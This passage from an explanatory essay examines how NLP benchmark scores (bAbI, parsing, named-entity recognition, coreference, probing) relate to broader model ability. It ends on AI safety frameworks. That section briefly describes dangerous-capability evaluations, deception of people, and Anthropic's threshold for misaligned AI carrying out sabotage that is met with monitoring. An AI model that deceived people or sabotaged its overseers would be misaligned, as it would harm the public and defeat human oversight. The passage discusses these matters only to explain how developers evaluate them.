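| Same type of network, not pretrained | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| BERT-Base | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| BERT-Large | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| T5-Large | 86.3 | 86.8 |

Every model improved after Bai and colleagues added parse trees. When they replaced the trees with random connections on three of the tests, most or all of the gain disappeared, so the trees themselves contributed something. *Syntax-Infused Transformer and BERT models for Machine Translation and Natural Language Understanding* (Sundararaman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) had earlier reported that grammatical features improved BERT on several GLUE tests.

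These results are hard to reconcile with those of Sachan and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy. The two studies used different tasks and gave the model the tree in different ways. Sachan and colleagues also kept the training settings that suited plain BERT, which may have made the tree versions perform worse, whereas Bai and colleagues searched for the best settings for theirs.

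Even in the favourable results, parses helped most when a model had learned least from text. The network without pretraining gained 2.7 points, while T5-Large, the strongest model, gained 0.5. Some of the largest gains were on tests with little training data. RoBERTa-Base rose from 73.8% to 81.2% on one with about 2,500 examples. Bai and colleagues write that more training data can make up for a lack of grammatical information. *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) likewise reports that learning from parses improved a model's handling of grammar when training data were scarce.

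### Better grammar without better answers

The experiments above added parses to models already trained on plain text. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models from the start on text with the parse written in as labelled brackets. The brackets more than double the length of the text, which gives the model more computation per word. As a control, they trained other models on text with a meaningless filler symbol after every word.

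The table shows three of their models with 500 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The grammar test checks whether a model rates a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. The summary score measures how much a model's summary overlaps with one written by a person.

| Training text | Grammar test | News summaries | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.3 | 23.1 | 70.5 |
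| With parses | 82.8 | 23.6 | 70.1 |
| With filler | 70.9 | 23.4 | 70.3 |

Adding parses raised scores on the grammar test by more than ten points. It raised summary scores by half a point, and the filler alone accounted for over half of that gain. On yes-or-no questions, the differences were within the variation between repeated runs.

Wang and colleagues then trained models with a billion parameters, still small by current standards, on about 100 billion words and word pieces. The best model with parses remained ahead on grammar, but its average accuracy on 11 other tasks was similar to that of a model with filler. Anyone tracking progress with the grammar test would have seen a large advance that made no clear difference to those tasks. Measuring the grammar inside a model may be no better a guide. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that how accurately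 parse trees could be recovered from 32 models' internal layers did not predict even the models' scores on grammar tests.

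## The bAbI tasks: twenty prerequisites for answering questions

Parsing and role labelling divide language understanding into layers of linguistic analysis. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook, 2015) divided it by kind of reasoning. The paper introduced the bAbI tasks, twenty sets of very short stories with questions. One task requires a system to combine two facts, and others require counting, simple deduction or finding a route. In the school science exams that other researchers were using, one question could require coreference, deduction and common sense at once, so a wrong answer didn't show which of these a system lacked.

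A simulator resembling an old text adventure game generates the stories. Characters walk between rooms and pick things up, and the simulator describes their moves in simple English with a vocabulary of about 150 words. It can work out the right answers because it tracks where everything is. The table adapts three of the published examples.

| Task | Story | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | Bob went to the kitchen. John is in the playground. John picked up the football. | Where is the football? | Playground |
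| Basic induction | Lily is a swan. Lily is white. Greg is a swan. | What colour is Greg? | White |
| Path finding | The kitchen is north of the hallway. The den is east of the hallway. | How do you go from den to kitchen? | West, north |

Two of the tasks cover coreference, but a system never has to mark which words refer to the same person. After reading that Daniel was in the kitchen and "then he went to the studio", it only has to answer that Daniel is in the studio. This avoids one weakness of the older component tests, which required systems to produce a particular linguistic analysis.

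### What passing and failing were supposed to show

Weston and colleagues modelled the tasks on software testing, where each basic test checks one function as independently as possible. A system passes a task if it answers 95% of the questions correctly, a threshold they call arbitrary.

"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" argued that a system failing any of the twenty tasks would probably also fail real-world tasks that need the same kind of reasoning, though a system passing all twenty would not necessarily be close to full reasoning. It also made a stronger claim, that the tasks were prerequisites for any system meant to converse with a human. The first claim could be true even if the stronger one is false. A system that can't find its way between three rooms will probably give bad directions in a real building, but it might still converse well about most other things.

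The tasks were also meant to test whether a method could learn the reasoning from 1,000 example questions per task. Weston and colleagues considered hand-written solutions irrelevant to that purpose.

### Networks that passed

With 1,000 examples per task, a standard neural network for reading text averaged 49% accuracy. A more traditional system, which used Stanford's coreference resolver and a role labeller from Collobert and colleagues, averaged 79% and failed nine tasks.

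Weston and colleagues' own system was a memory network, which stores each sentence of the story separately and searches them in steps. For the football question, it first picks "John picked up the football" as the sentence that best matches the question. It then picks "John is in the playground" as the best match for both the question and the sentence it has already found. An extended version averaged 93% and failed four tasks. But the researchers gave this network extra help in training by labeling the sentences each answer depended on.

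Later networks learned from the answers alone, usually with ten times as many examples. The table gives results that Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) collected in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, all with 10,000 examples per task.

| Network | Mean error | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end memory network | 4.2% | 3 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 3.8% | 2 |
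| Recurrent entity network | 0.5% | 0 |

Google DeepMind's Differentiable Neural Computer learns when to write to a separate memory and when to read from it. Henaff and colleagues' recurrent entity network has a set of memory slots that can each follow one person or object. If Mary is carrying the milk and walks to the garden, the network should update both Mary's slot and the milk's. When Henaff and colleagues inspected a version of the network after such a story, the milk's slot pointed to the garden.

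The entity network was the first to pass all twenty tasks, but under favourable conditions. Henaff and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task and kept the best of ten attempts, whereas the Differentiable Neural Computer learned all the tasks together. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) reports that the entity network, when trained jointly, at best failed four tasks, with a mean error of 7.4%. It also reports that a newer network trained this way passed all twenty, with a mean error of 0.2%.

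The number of training examples mattered even more. With the original 1,000 per task, the entity network failed fifteen tasks and got 30% of answers wrong. Henaff and colleagues called passing the tasks with so few examples an open problem.

### Answering without the question

A model could sometimes score high on a task without doing the reasoning the task was named after. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton trained a memory network on stories with randomly assigned questions, so that it had to guess each answer from the story alone. It was right more than half the time on 14 of the 20 tasks.

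On the task with two supporting facts, the network scored 86% without the real question and 100% with it. On counting, it scored 85% without the question and 94% with it. On the task with three supporting facts, it did better without the question, scoring 60% rather than 39%. When Kaushik and Lipton scrambled the stories and kept the questions, the network still scored 91% on comparing sizes, against 93% when both were intact. This may be because objects keep roughly the same relative sizes from story to story, so that a cupboard never fits in a box.

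Kaushik and Lipton ran the same check on SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. A different network's F1 on SQuAD fell from 79% to 15% without the questions and to 4% without the articles. Their results mean that a pass on some of the bAbI tasks was weak evidence that a network had combined the facts in the story, though they don't prove that the best networks relied on shortcuts.

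### New combinations and real books

Henaff and colleagues also tried the entity network on real children's books. It read twenty sentences and then chose, from ten candidates, the word missing from the next sentence. The general version of the network found 48% of missing names, and a simplified version found 62%. The best competing system found 73%, but it had the advantage of being able to look back at the story after seeing the question.

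Networks built for bAbI could fail even within its toy world. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) trained systems on seven of the original tasks and tested them on stories that mixed the same elements in new ways. For example, one task involves following pronouns and another involves tracking objects that people carry. A new question might require both. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. STM was the best bAbI network at the time, and RoBERTa and T5 are general pretrained models.

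| System | Original tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Entity network | 96.8 | 22.2 |
| STM | 99.4 | 26.7 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0 | 57.7 |
| T5 | 99.8 | 62.7 |

The original scores did not predict that the pretrained models would cope so much better. Part of the problem was that the training stories were too narrow. When Tamari and colleagues trained T5 on more varied stories, with about a quarter as many examples, it reached 95.8% on the new combinations and 84.8% on a harder mixture of twelve tasks.

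The bAbI scores were also a poor way to choose between methods. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained and tested 20 question-answering methods on 32 benchmarks. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. SQuAD's ranking had a τ of at least 0.77 with those of five other benchmarks written by people. Its τ was never above 0.03 with the seven bAbI tasks that Tamari and colleagues used.

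On bAbI, most methods scored either close to 100% or close to chance, so the scores gave little basis for ranking them. The artificial text was not the cause. Liu and colleagues generated another benchmark from a database of facts, with no ordinary sentences, and it ranked the methods much as SQuAD did.

### General language models on the same tasks

The entity network passed every task but could do little else, while GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, had much broader abilities but did not pass them all. Yang, Ishay and Lee tested a late-2022 version of GPT-3 on all twenty tasks in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023). GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt, whereas the entity network had trained on 10,000 per task. The last column gives GPT-3's accuracy when the examples also showed the relevant reasoning.

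| Task | Entity network | GPT-3 | GPT-3 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting fact | 100.0 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Two supporting facts | 99.9 | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| Three supporting facts | 95.9 | 39.6 | 54.1 |
| Positional reasoning | 99.5 | 66.0 | 70.8 |
| Path finding | 97.7 | 21.0 | 28.7 |
| Average of all twenty | 99.5 | 80.3 | 86.2 |

GPT-3 passed six of the twenty tasks, or ten with reasoning. Yet it could summarise articles, translate between languages and write computer programs. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a closely related model, at about the same time. So the tasks were not prerequisites for conversing with a human, and anyone who used them in 2022 to judge how far off a system that could do so was would have been badly misled.

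The weaker claim held up better, because GPT-3's failures on positional reasoning and path finding were informative about similar problems, though they were a poor guide to its general ability. On a separate set of spatial puzzles, its accuracy with reasoning fell from 61% on one-step problems to 35% on five-step ones.

Yang and colleagues also found where GPT-3 went wrong. They had it translate the sentences into logical statements, then passed these to a conventional program that applied hand-written rules. This combination answered 99.99% of the questions correctly, and its only two "errors" were on questions with ambiguous answers. GPT-3 had therefore understood the individual sentences almost perfectly but struggled to combine them. A low score on path finding mostly reflected difficulty with search rather than a failure to understand text.

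### Hiding the stories in long books

*BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) made the tasks harder by scattering each story's sentences through the text of a book. Even without the book text, the median score among general models was 99% with one supporting fact, 64% with two and 38% with three. Among 34 models, only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on the two-fact task, and neither did so once the researchers added book text. With one fact to find, GPT-4 stayed above 85% up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), an eighth of the length it could accept.

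Much smaller models did better after training on the tasks. Kuratov and colleagues added a memory to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 137 million parameters, and trained it on 10,000 examples per task. It clearly outperformed GPT-4 on them, although GPT-2 was far weaker at almost everything else. One version could still answer single-fact questions in texts of 50 million tokens.

The general models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones handle long texts better, but other artificial tests still expose weaknesses. On *Oolong* (2025), which tests whether models can combine information from across a long text, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 91 at 8,000 tokens to 62 at 128,000. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models, including GPT 5.4 and Opus 4.6, did well at first but much worse on harder versions.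 These models could also write complex software, so their low scores on artificial stories were again a poor guide to their other abilities.

### The tasks as a diagnostic tool

Much of this evidence is against using bAbI to measure general progress, which was only one of its purposes. Weston and colleagues also wanted to expose specific weaknesses in learning methods and prompt better designs. They warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data and that any method that did well on them should also be shown to work elsewhere.

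bAbI worked well as a diagnostic tool from the start. The first memory network scored 47% on yes-or-no questions, no better than chance, which surprised its designers. They realised that its scoring formula could not take the question, the supporting fact and the possible answer into account together. A more flexible formula raised accuracy to 100%. The network also failed on questions with three supporting facts because it always stopped after finding two. Letting it determine when to stop raised accuracy on those questions from 20% to 100%.

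Later researchers used the tasks in the same way. *MEMO* (2020) describes a network that passed 14 tasks when it kept its memories separate, 18 when it could also read them repeatedly, and all 20 after a change that stabilised its calculations. Some of the designs also worked on real questions, and *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) reports excellent results on the WebQuestions benchmark.

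The tasks are still used for this purpose. In autumn 2026, *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* and *Voltic* both used BABILong to evaluate memory designs.

But bAbI could mislead even about which designs were promising. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) lists a mean error of 22.1% for a plain Transformer trained only on 10,000 examples per task. The Differentiable Neural Computer averaged 12.8% across training runs, and several other memory networks did better still. Yet BERT, GPT-3 and most of the leading language models since are Transformers. Training on bAbI stories could not show the Transformer's great advantage, which was how much it could learn from huge amounts of ordinary text.

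## Modern language models on the old component tests

Unlike the bAbI tasks, the older component tests require a tag for every word, a tree for every sentence, or a list of names with exact boundaries. Researchers have given these tests to many general language models, with similar results. Without examples, a model often scores far below a small program built for the task. A few worked examples can raise its score a lot, and training on thousands of sentences usually brings its score close to or above the specialised program's.

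### ChatGPT in 2023

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested it on 20 datasets for *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* It did well on tasks that depend on reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, but had more trouble with sequence tagging, which means labelling the words of a sentence one by one. The sequence tagging test was named entity recognition, the task on which the best system at MUC-6 had nearly matched human annotators in 1995.

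Han, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 14 kinds of extraction in *Is Information Extraction Solved by ChatGPT?* and found it far behind the best specialised systems. They then asked how much of the gap was real. Standard scoring requires an exact match, so a model that answers "the Coca-Cola company" gets no credit if the answer key has "Coca-Cola". They proposed a softer rule that accepts near matches. They also found that ChatGPT's most common error was to mark text that the annotators had left unmarked, which made them doubt the quality of the answer keys.

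Yet the same ChatGPT could summarise a news article and answer questions about it.

### Parsing with and without examples

In early 2025, most general language models seemed unable to parse sentences. Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing*, compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with programs that drew a parse tree without seeing the sentence. Most of the models could not beat the best of these programs.

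Newer and larger models do better, especially when given examples. The table shows their labelled attachment scores (LAS), the percentage of words given both the right head and the right label. The English results come from *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, 2026), the Arabic results from *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models*, and the African-language results from *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026).

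| Language | Model | No examples | With examples | Trained parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | gpt-oss-120b | 64.7 | 72.4 | 88.0 |
| English | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.9 | 73.2 | 88.0 |
| Arabic | GPT-5.2 | 72.8 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Arabic | Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 88.2 | 89.3 |
| Nine African languages | GPT-5.2 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| Nine African languages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4 | 59.2 | 77.5 |

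The researchers chose the examples in different ways. For Arabic, each prompt contained the ten training sentences most similar to the one the model had to parse. For English, it contained three sentences with a similar sequence of parts of speech, and for the African languages, five sentences drawn at random from the same language. The treebanks also differ in difficulty, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

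GPT-5.2 has presumably read far less Wolof or Efik than Arabic, which probably explains some of the difference between its scores of 16.5 and 72.8. But a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation for low scores, because both models in the English rows had read vast amounts of English and still got more than a third of the words wrong without examples.

These scores are weak evidence of what the same models could do elsewhere. GPT-5.2 scored 16.5 on parsing, though it could already write working software. Even within the African test, it labeled 76% of words with the right part of speech in the same answers that contained the poor parses.

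Fine-tuning, which means further training on one task, closes the gap in English. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned several general models on a slightly older version of the English treebank that Afridi and colleagues later used. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an LAS of 93.5 and Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B reached 94.1, against 91.5 for an established parser. Fine-tuned open-weight models also had the best LAS in all 17 languages that Matsuda and colleagues tried. They checked for memorisation of the test answers and found no sign of it for heads and labels, though the models may have seen the part-of-speech tags before.

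Matsuda and colleagues add that a model fine-tuned for parsing "clearly performs worse on other tasks". They give no figures, and think that mixing other tasks into the training might prevent this. So someone who tracked such a model's parsing score during training would have seen the score rise steeply while the model became less useful overall.

### Names and semantic roles

General models still have trouble with named entity recognition. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three of the cheaper models of 2025 could do the task with only the written guidelines that the human annotators had received. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, had an average F1 of 50% against a human annotator's answers, while two human annotators agreed with each other at 74%.

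Much of the trouble came from deciding what counts as a name. On one set of English sentences, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, apparently because it included general references to organisations. Even if those had included all 682 names that people marked, its precision would have been 54% and its F1 70%. In Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30% to 60% fewer names than people did.

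Adding examples can change scores enough to reorder the models. In *IntLawNER* (2026), a test of finding names and legal references in texts on international law, every model improved with five examples in the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 0.5 points of F1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.8 and went from nearly last to second place. Adding examples is one of the simplest forms of elicitation, the evaluators' term for trying to get a model's best performance on a test.

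Semantic role labelling shows an even larger jump, though after much more training. The standard labels for the main roles run from ARG0 to ARG5, and what ARG2 means depends on the verb. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, marked the verbs for Llama 3 8B and gave it a description of each verb's roles. Its F1 rose from 18.9% to 88.1% after fine-tuning on about 75,000 sentences, close to the best earlier system's 88.6%.

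### Whether a coreference score measures coreference

General models have recently nearly caught up on coreference too. In an annual competition covering many languages, specialised systems were about 13 points ahead of language models until 2025. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) lists four language-model entries, two fine-tuned and two that relied on prompting. A year later, according to *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026), the best specialised system scored 77.1 and the best fine-tuned language model scored 74.3. *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026* (Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau, 2026) describes that language model, a version of Google's Gemma 3. It was trained first on all the languages together and then on each dataset separately, which gave it a chance to learn each dataset's own rules.

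Those rules differ because researchers have never settled on one definition of coreference. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) lists competing definitions as one of two basic weaknesses of the standard tests. In a general statement such as "Parents are busy, and parents need sleep", it isn't clear whether the two mentions of parents refer to the same people or to anyone in particular. A system can therefore lose points on one dataset for an answer that counts as correct on another.

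The other weakness is poor convergent validity. Two tests of the same ability should rank systems in roughly the same order, but Porada found that coreference benchmarks often do not. The best system on one benchmark may therefore be the wrong choice for another kind of text.

Porada and Jackie Cheung found a case of this in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (2024). A Winograd schema is a pronoun puzzle designed to require common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Researchers had assumed that a system that could solve these puzzles could also handle the easier pronouns of ordinary text. Prompted language models did very well on the puzzles. But on some pronouns in OntoNotes, a standard collection of news, conversation and other text, they did worse than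 a system trained for coreference.

Porada and Cheung combined a prompted model with the trained system, and the combination was more accurate overall than either alone. That suggests the two were good at different cases, and that the puzzles and the ordinary pronouns require overlapping but distinct abilities. A system's score on the puzzles, which require common sense, would have been a poor guide to its score on the easier pronouns in OntoNotes, and vice versa.

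Even the steady rise in coreference scores only partly reflected work on coreference. In *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models* (2024), Porada, Zou and Cheung rebuilt five well-known systems on the same underlying language models. Most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared, because it had come from better general models. The oldest of the five designs performed best on unfamiliar kinds of text.

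### Why models score low without examples

A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability. It could also mean that the model does not know the benchmark's conventions, that it answers in the wrong format, or that the answer key is wrong. All of these can contribute to the same low score.

The large gains from a few examples are strong evidence that low scores without examples don't simply reflect a lack of ability. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters. Five sentences, or about a hundred words, are too few to teach anyone the grammar of Hausa, but they can show which labels to use, how to lay out the answer and which of two reasonable analyses the annotators preferred. GPT-5.2's score rose from 16.5 to 52.5 with five example sentences, so most of the knowledge behind the new correct answers must already have been in the model.

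The sentence "Maria did not sell the car" shows how much conventions can matter. Under Universal Dependencies, "sell" is the root, and both "Maria" and "did" depend on it. The African treebanks use a related scheme that treats auxiliary verbs as heads, so "did" is the root, and "Maria" and "sell" depend on it. A model that analyzed the sentence perfectly under the first scheme would get at most three of the six heads right under the second. Neither scheme is more correct, and software can convert one into the other.

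The Arabic results contain similar cases. The word for "students", *talaba*, has a feminine singular form but a masculine plural meaning. The answer key records the form, and Gemini 3 Flash often lost points by giving the meaning. It also did poorly on the case value "undefined", which the key uses for many nouns that show no case ending. Apart from that value, its accuracy on grammatical case was within 0.2 points of the specialised tagger's.

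Small differences like these add up when the scoring is strict. One Arabic test counts a word as correct only if all 14 of its grammatical features are right. Without examples, GPT-5.2 had an average F1 of 90% on the individual features but got only 40% of words entirely right. With ten examples, these figures rose to 98% and 86%.

Specialised programs can also lose points because of annotation conventions. The Arabic treebank allows a passage to have several roots, and 545 of its 1,918 test passages do. The older version of the dedicated parser always produced exactly one root and scored 87.5, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash with examples. When the researchers let the same network produce several roots, without further training, its score rose to 89.3 and it was ahead again.

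Output format is a minor problem in the narrow sense that a program can nearly always read the models' answers. In Afridi and colleagues' English test, at least 99.7% of the models' answers were valid, even without examples. Han and colleagues also found that ChatGPT rarely gave unusable answers.

An experiment with Qwen3, an open-weight model, separates the effects of format and convention more directly. Its LAS on Arabic was 28.9 without examples. One example chosen to be as different as possible from the test sentence raised the score to about 30, a random example to 46.3, and the most similar example to 61.5. All the examples showed the required format equally well, so format cannot explain most of the gain. A similar sentence is more likely to show how the annotators treated the same construction. It may also share whole phrases with the test sentence, which would let the model copy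 part of the answer.

Written guidelines seem to supply some of the same information as examples. Ginn and Palmer (2025), in *LLM Dependency Parsing with In-Context Rules*, found that guidelines or explicit rules improved parsing in eight languages when the prompt had no examples, but the benefit disappeared with a few examples. Guidelines also don't guarantee that a model will follow the conventions. The models that Blevins and colleagues tested had the full guidelines and still missed several of their finer points.

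A model's training sometimes overrides its instructions. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually found a name's boundaries but often gave it the wrong type, which accounted for 38% of its errors. For example, it labelled "Permian" as a place, probably because its training data included text about the Permian region. Other researchers found that boundaries were the larger problem. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used language models to label names in OntoNotes, and the best set of labels had an F1 of 71%. About 30% of that set's errors were names with partly correct boundaries, and only 9% were names with the wrong type.

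Faulty or debatable answer keys also account for some lost points. In the same test of Llama 3.1, the key for one sentence did not mark "Super 12", a rugby competition, although the guidelines have a broad category for miscellaneous names. In Kinyarwanda, one of the nine African languages, two trained native speakers agreed on the head and label of only 76% of words before they discussed their differences. A parser trained on the final version scored 79%. It had learned how the team settled its disagreements from hundreds of sentences, and a model given five examples had little chance to learn this. Still, disagreement among people cannot explain the whole gap. On names, the best model scored 50%, far below the 74% agreement between people.

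Some of the remaining errors look like missing ability. Even with three well-chosen examples, the English models attached 18% to 20% of words to the wrong head, compared with 9% for the trained parser. Buzaaba and colleagues found that in Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrongly made all the auxiliary verbs in a chain depend on one word. When Gemini 3 Flash split raw Arabic text into units, over half of its errors were words that did not occur in the text, including English words such as "village", which no annotation scheme requires.

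Examples did not fix every label either. Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro never produced the special label for possessive constructions in the African treebanks, although it chose the right head in 65% of these cases. With five examples, it got both the head and the label right only 7.5% of the time. Most of these constructions are in Kinyarwanda, where five average sentences contain seven or eight of them, so the prompt usually included the label. The model may not have recognised the construction, or it may have defaulted to broader labels it had already learned.

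Fine-tuning is weaker evidence about what a model could do beforehand, because training on thousands of sentences can teach a skill as well as a convention. When Matsuda and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they adjusted only about 27 million parameters, or 0.3% of the total, and they take this as a sign that the training drew on abilities the model already had. Llama 3's rise from 19% to 88% on semantic roles is harder to interpret. The model had descriptions of the roles from the start, but it also had to insert special tags around every phrase, and training on 75,000 sentences could have taught it almost any part of the task.

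Unfamiliar conventions seem to explain more of the low scores than any other single cause, though the models also make some real errors of analysis. The tests are still sound for checking whether a program follows a treebank's conventions. A linguist who needs consistent annotation wants a program that does, and for that purpose 72% is a poor score whatever its cause. But the score shouldn't be read as a measure of how well a model understands English.

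### Looking for the components inside the model

Defenders of the old division can reply that end-to-end models have learned the components internally. If a model works out grammatical structure while answering, linguists were right that understanding involves parsing and wrong only that someone had to build the parser separately. This would also explain why a few examples help so much, since the model would only need to learn how to report an analysis it already makes.

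The usual way to look for such structure is probing. To find out whether a model represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher would:

1. Run sentences with known tags through the model and save the numbers that each layer computes for each word.
2. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the tags from those numbers, while leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. Test the probe on new sentences. If it does well, the layer contains information from which the tags can be worked out.
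4. Repeat this for other layers and other components, and compare where each becomes easiest to recover.

Tenney and colleagues used this method and found the old pipeline's order in BERT's layers. This is the best-known evidence for the defence, because nobody had designed BERT to follow that order.

However, a probe is also trained, so a successful one may have learned the task from its own training data instead of reading the answer out of the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "car" might always be a 7 and "sold" always a 12. The labels are unrelated to grammar, and a probe can only get them right by memorising them.

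Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. Suppose one probe gets 97% of real tags right and 92% of random ones, while a simpler probe gets 96% and 70%. The first probe has the higher score on the real task, but its selectivity is only 5 points, so it could have memorised much of what it gets right. The simpler probe's selectivity is 26 points, which makes its score better evidence about the model. When Hewitt and Liang applied this test to ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, they found that the probes commonly used at the time were not very selective.

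A selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing information from BERT's internal representations and measuring how well it could still fill in hidden words. To remove parts of speech, for example, they trained a simple probe to find them, erased the pattern the probe relied on, and repeated this until no such probe could find them. As a control, they erased the same amount of randomly chosen information.

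Erasing information about parts of speech seriously damaged BERT's performance, but erasing phrase boundaries made almost no difference, even though a probe could recover those boundaries quite well. Across the properties tested, how easily a probe could find a property did not show how much BERT depended on it. BERT therefore seems to use only some of the old components it encodes.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), the most thorough account of the evidence since then, reviews 337 articles that had appeared by July 2025. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% recovered the grammatical information they were looking for. Graichen and colleagues conclude that Transformers acquire substantial knowledge of grammar, even allowing for journals' preference for positive results. They found that the information was most often easiest to recover in the middle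 layers, but they describe it as building up gradually in overlapping stages, which fits a strict pipeline poorly.

The review also gives reasons not to trust probes as a measure of skill. In tests of models' behavior, performance varied with the kind of grammar, such as being better on subject-verb agreement than on negation. The success of probes did not vary in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues had found the same mismatch in a single experiment, where their probes failed to predict the grammar scores of 32 models.

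Only 19% of the studies in the review intervened in a model to see whether its behaviour changed, as amnesic probing does. One of these, by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024), found a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Google's Gemma 2B that works in both English and Spanish. By altering the relevant numbers inside the model, they could make it predict a plural verb instead of a singular one, or the reverse. This is direct evidence that a model uses a piece of grammar, but there are few results like it. Most of the evidence is also limited to English and to one old model, as 69% of the articles studied only English and 58% of the results came from BERT and its variants.

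Teaching a model more about sentence structure does not reliably make it more useful, either. In *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) trained three models to restore missing punctuation, because punctuation often marks the edges of phrases. The models improved at this by 10 to 16 points. On 17 other tests, including name finding, role labelling and general language understanding, only 9 of the 51 results were better than the original models', two of them significantly, and many were worse. The extra training itself may have done harm, since one of the models also got worse after ordinary training on the same text. All three models were also very small by current standards.

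The defence is probably right in part, because models learn a good deal of grammar and at least sometimes use it. But a standalone score is still not a good measure of the component, because it also depends on how well the model can report its analysis in a particular treebank's terms. To answer a user's question in Swahili, the model needs the analysis but doesn't have to report it.

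## How safety frameworks turn subtask scores into decisions

Someone who read too much into a parsing score might have chosen the wrong parser, but a developer that misreads a dangerous-capability test could release a model without the safeguards it needs.

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) set out the reasoning behind such tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The group, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, was concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They wanted developers to test whether an AI system could do something seriously harmful or help someone do it (dangerous-capability evaluations), and separately whether it tended to use its abilities that way (alignment evaluations). Worrying results could lead a developer to pause training, restrict or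 cancel a release, or tighten security.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deceiving people and building new AI systems, but gave no rule for combining them. They expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several capabilities at once, and left the question of which combinations were most dangerous to later research. They also noted that a model need not have every ability itself, because a user, hired workers or another AI system could sometimes supply what it lacked.

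### Anthropic's framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing such risks. Anthropic adopted its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the early versions set out which safeguards each level of capability required, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that would require them.

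A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, has four.

| Threshold | What AI systems could do | Safeguards Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Filters that block dangerous requests, searches for ways around the filters, and security controls |
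| New chemical and biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Logs of all critical AI development, ambitious security research and outside review |

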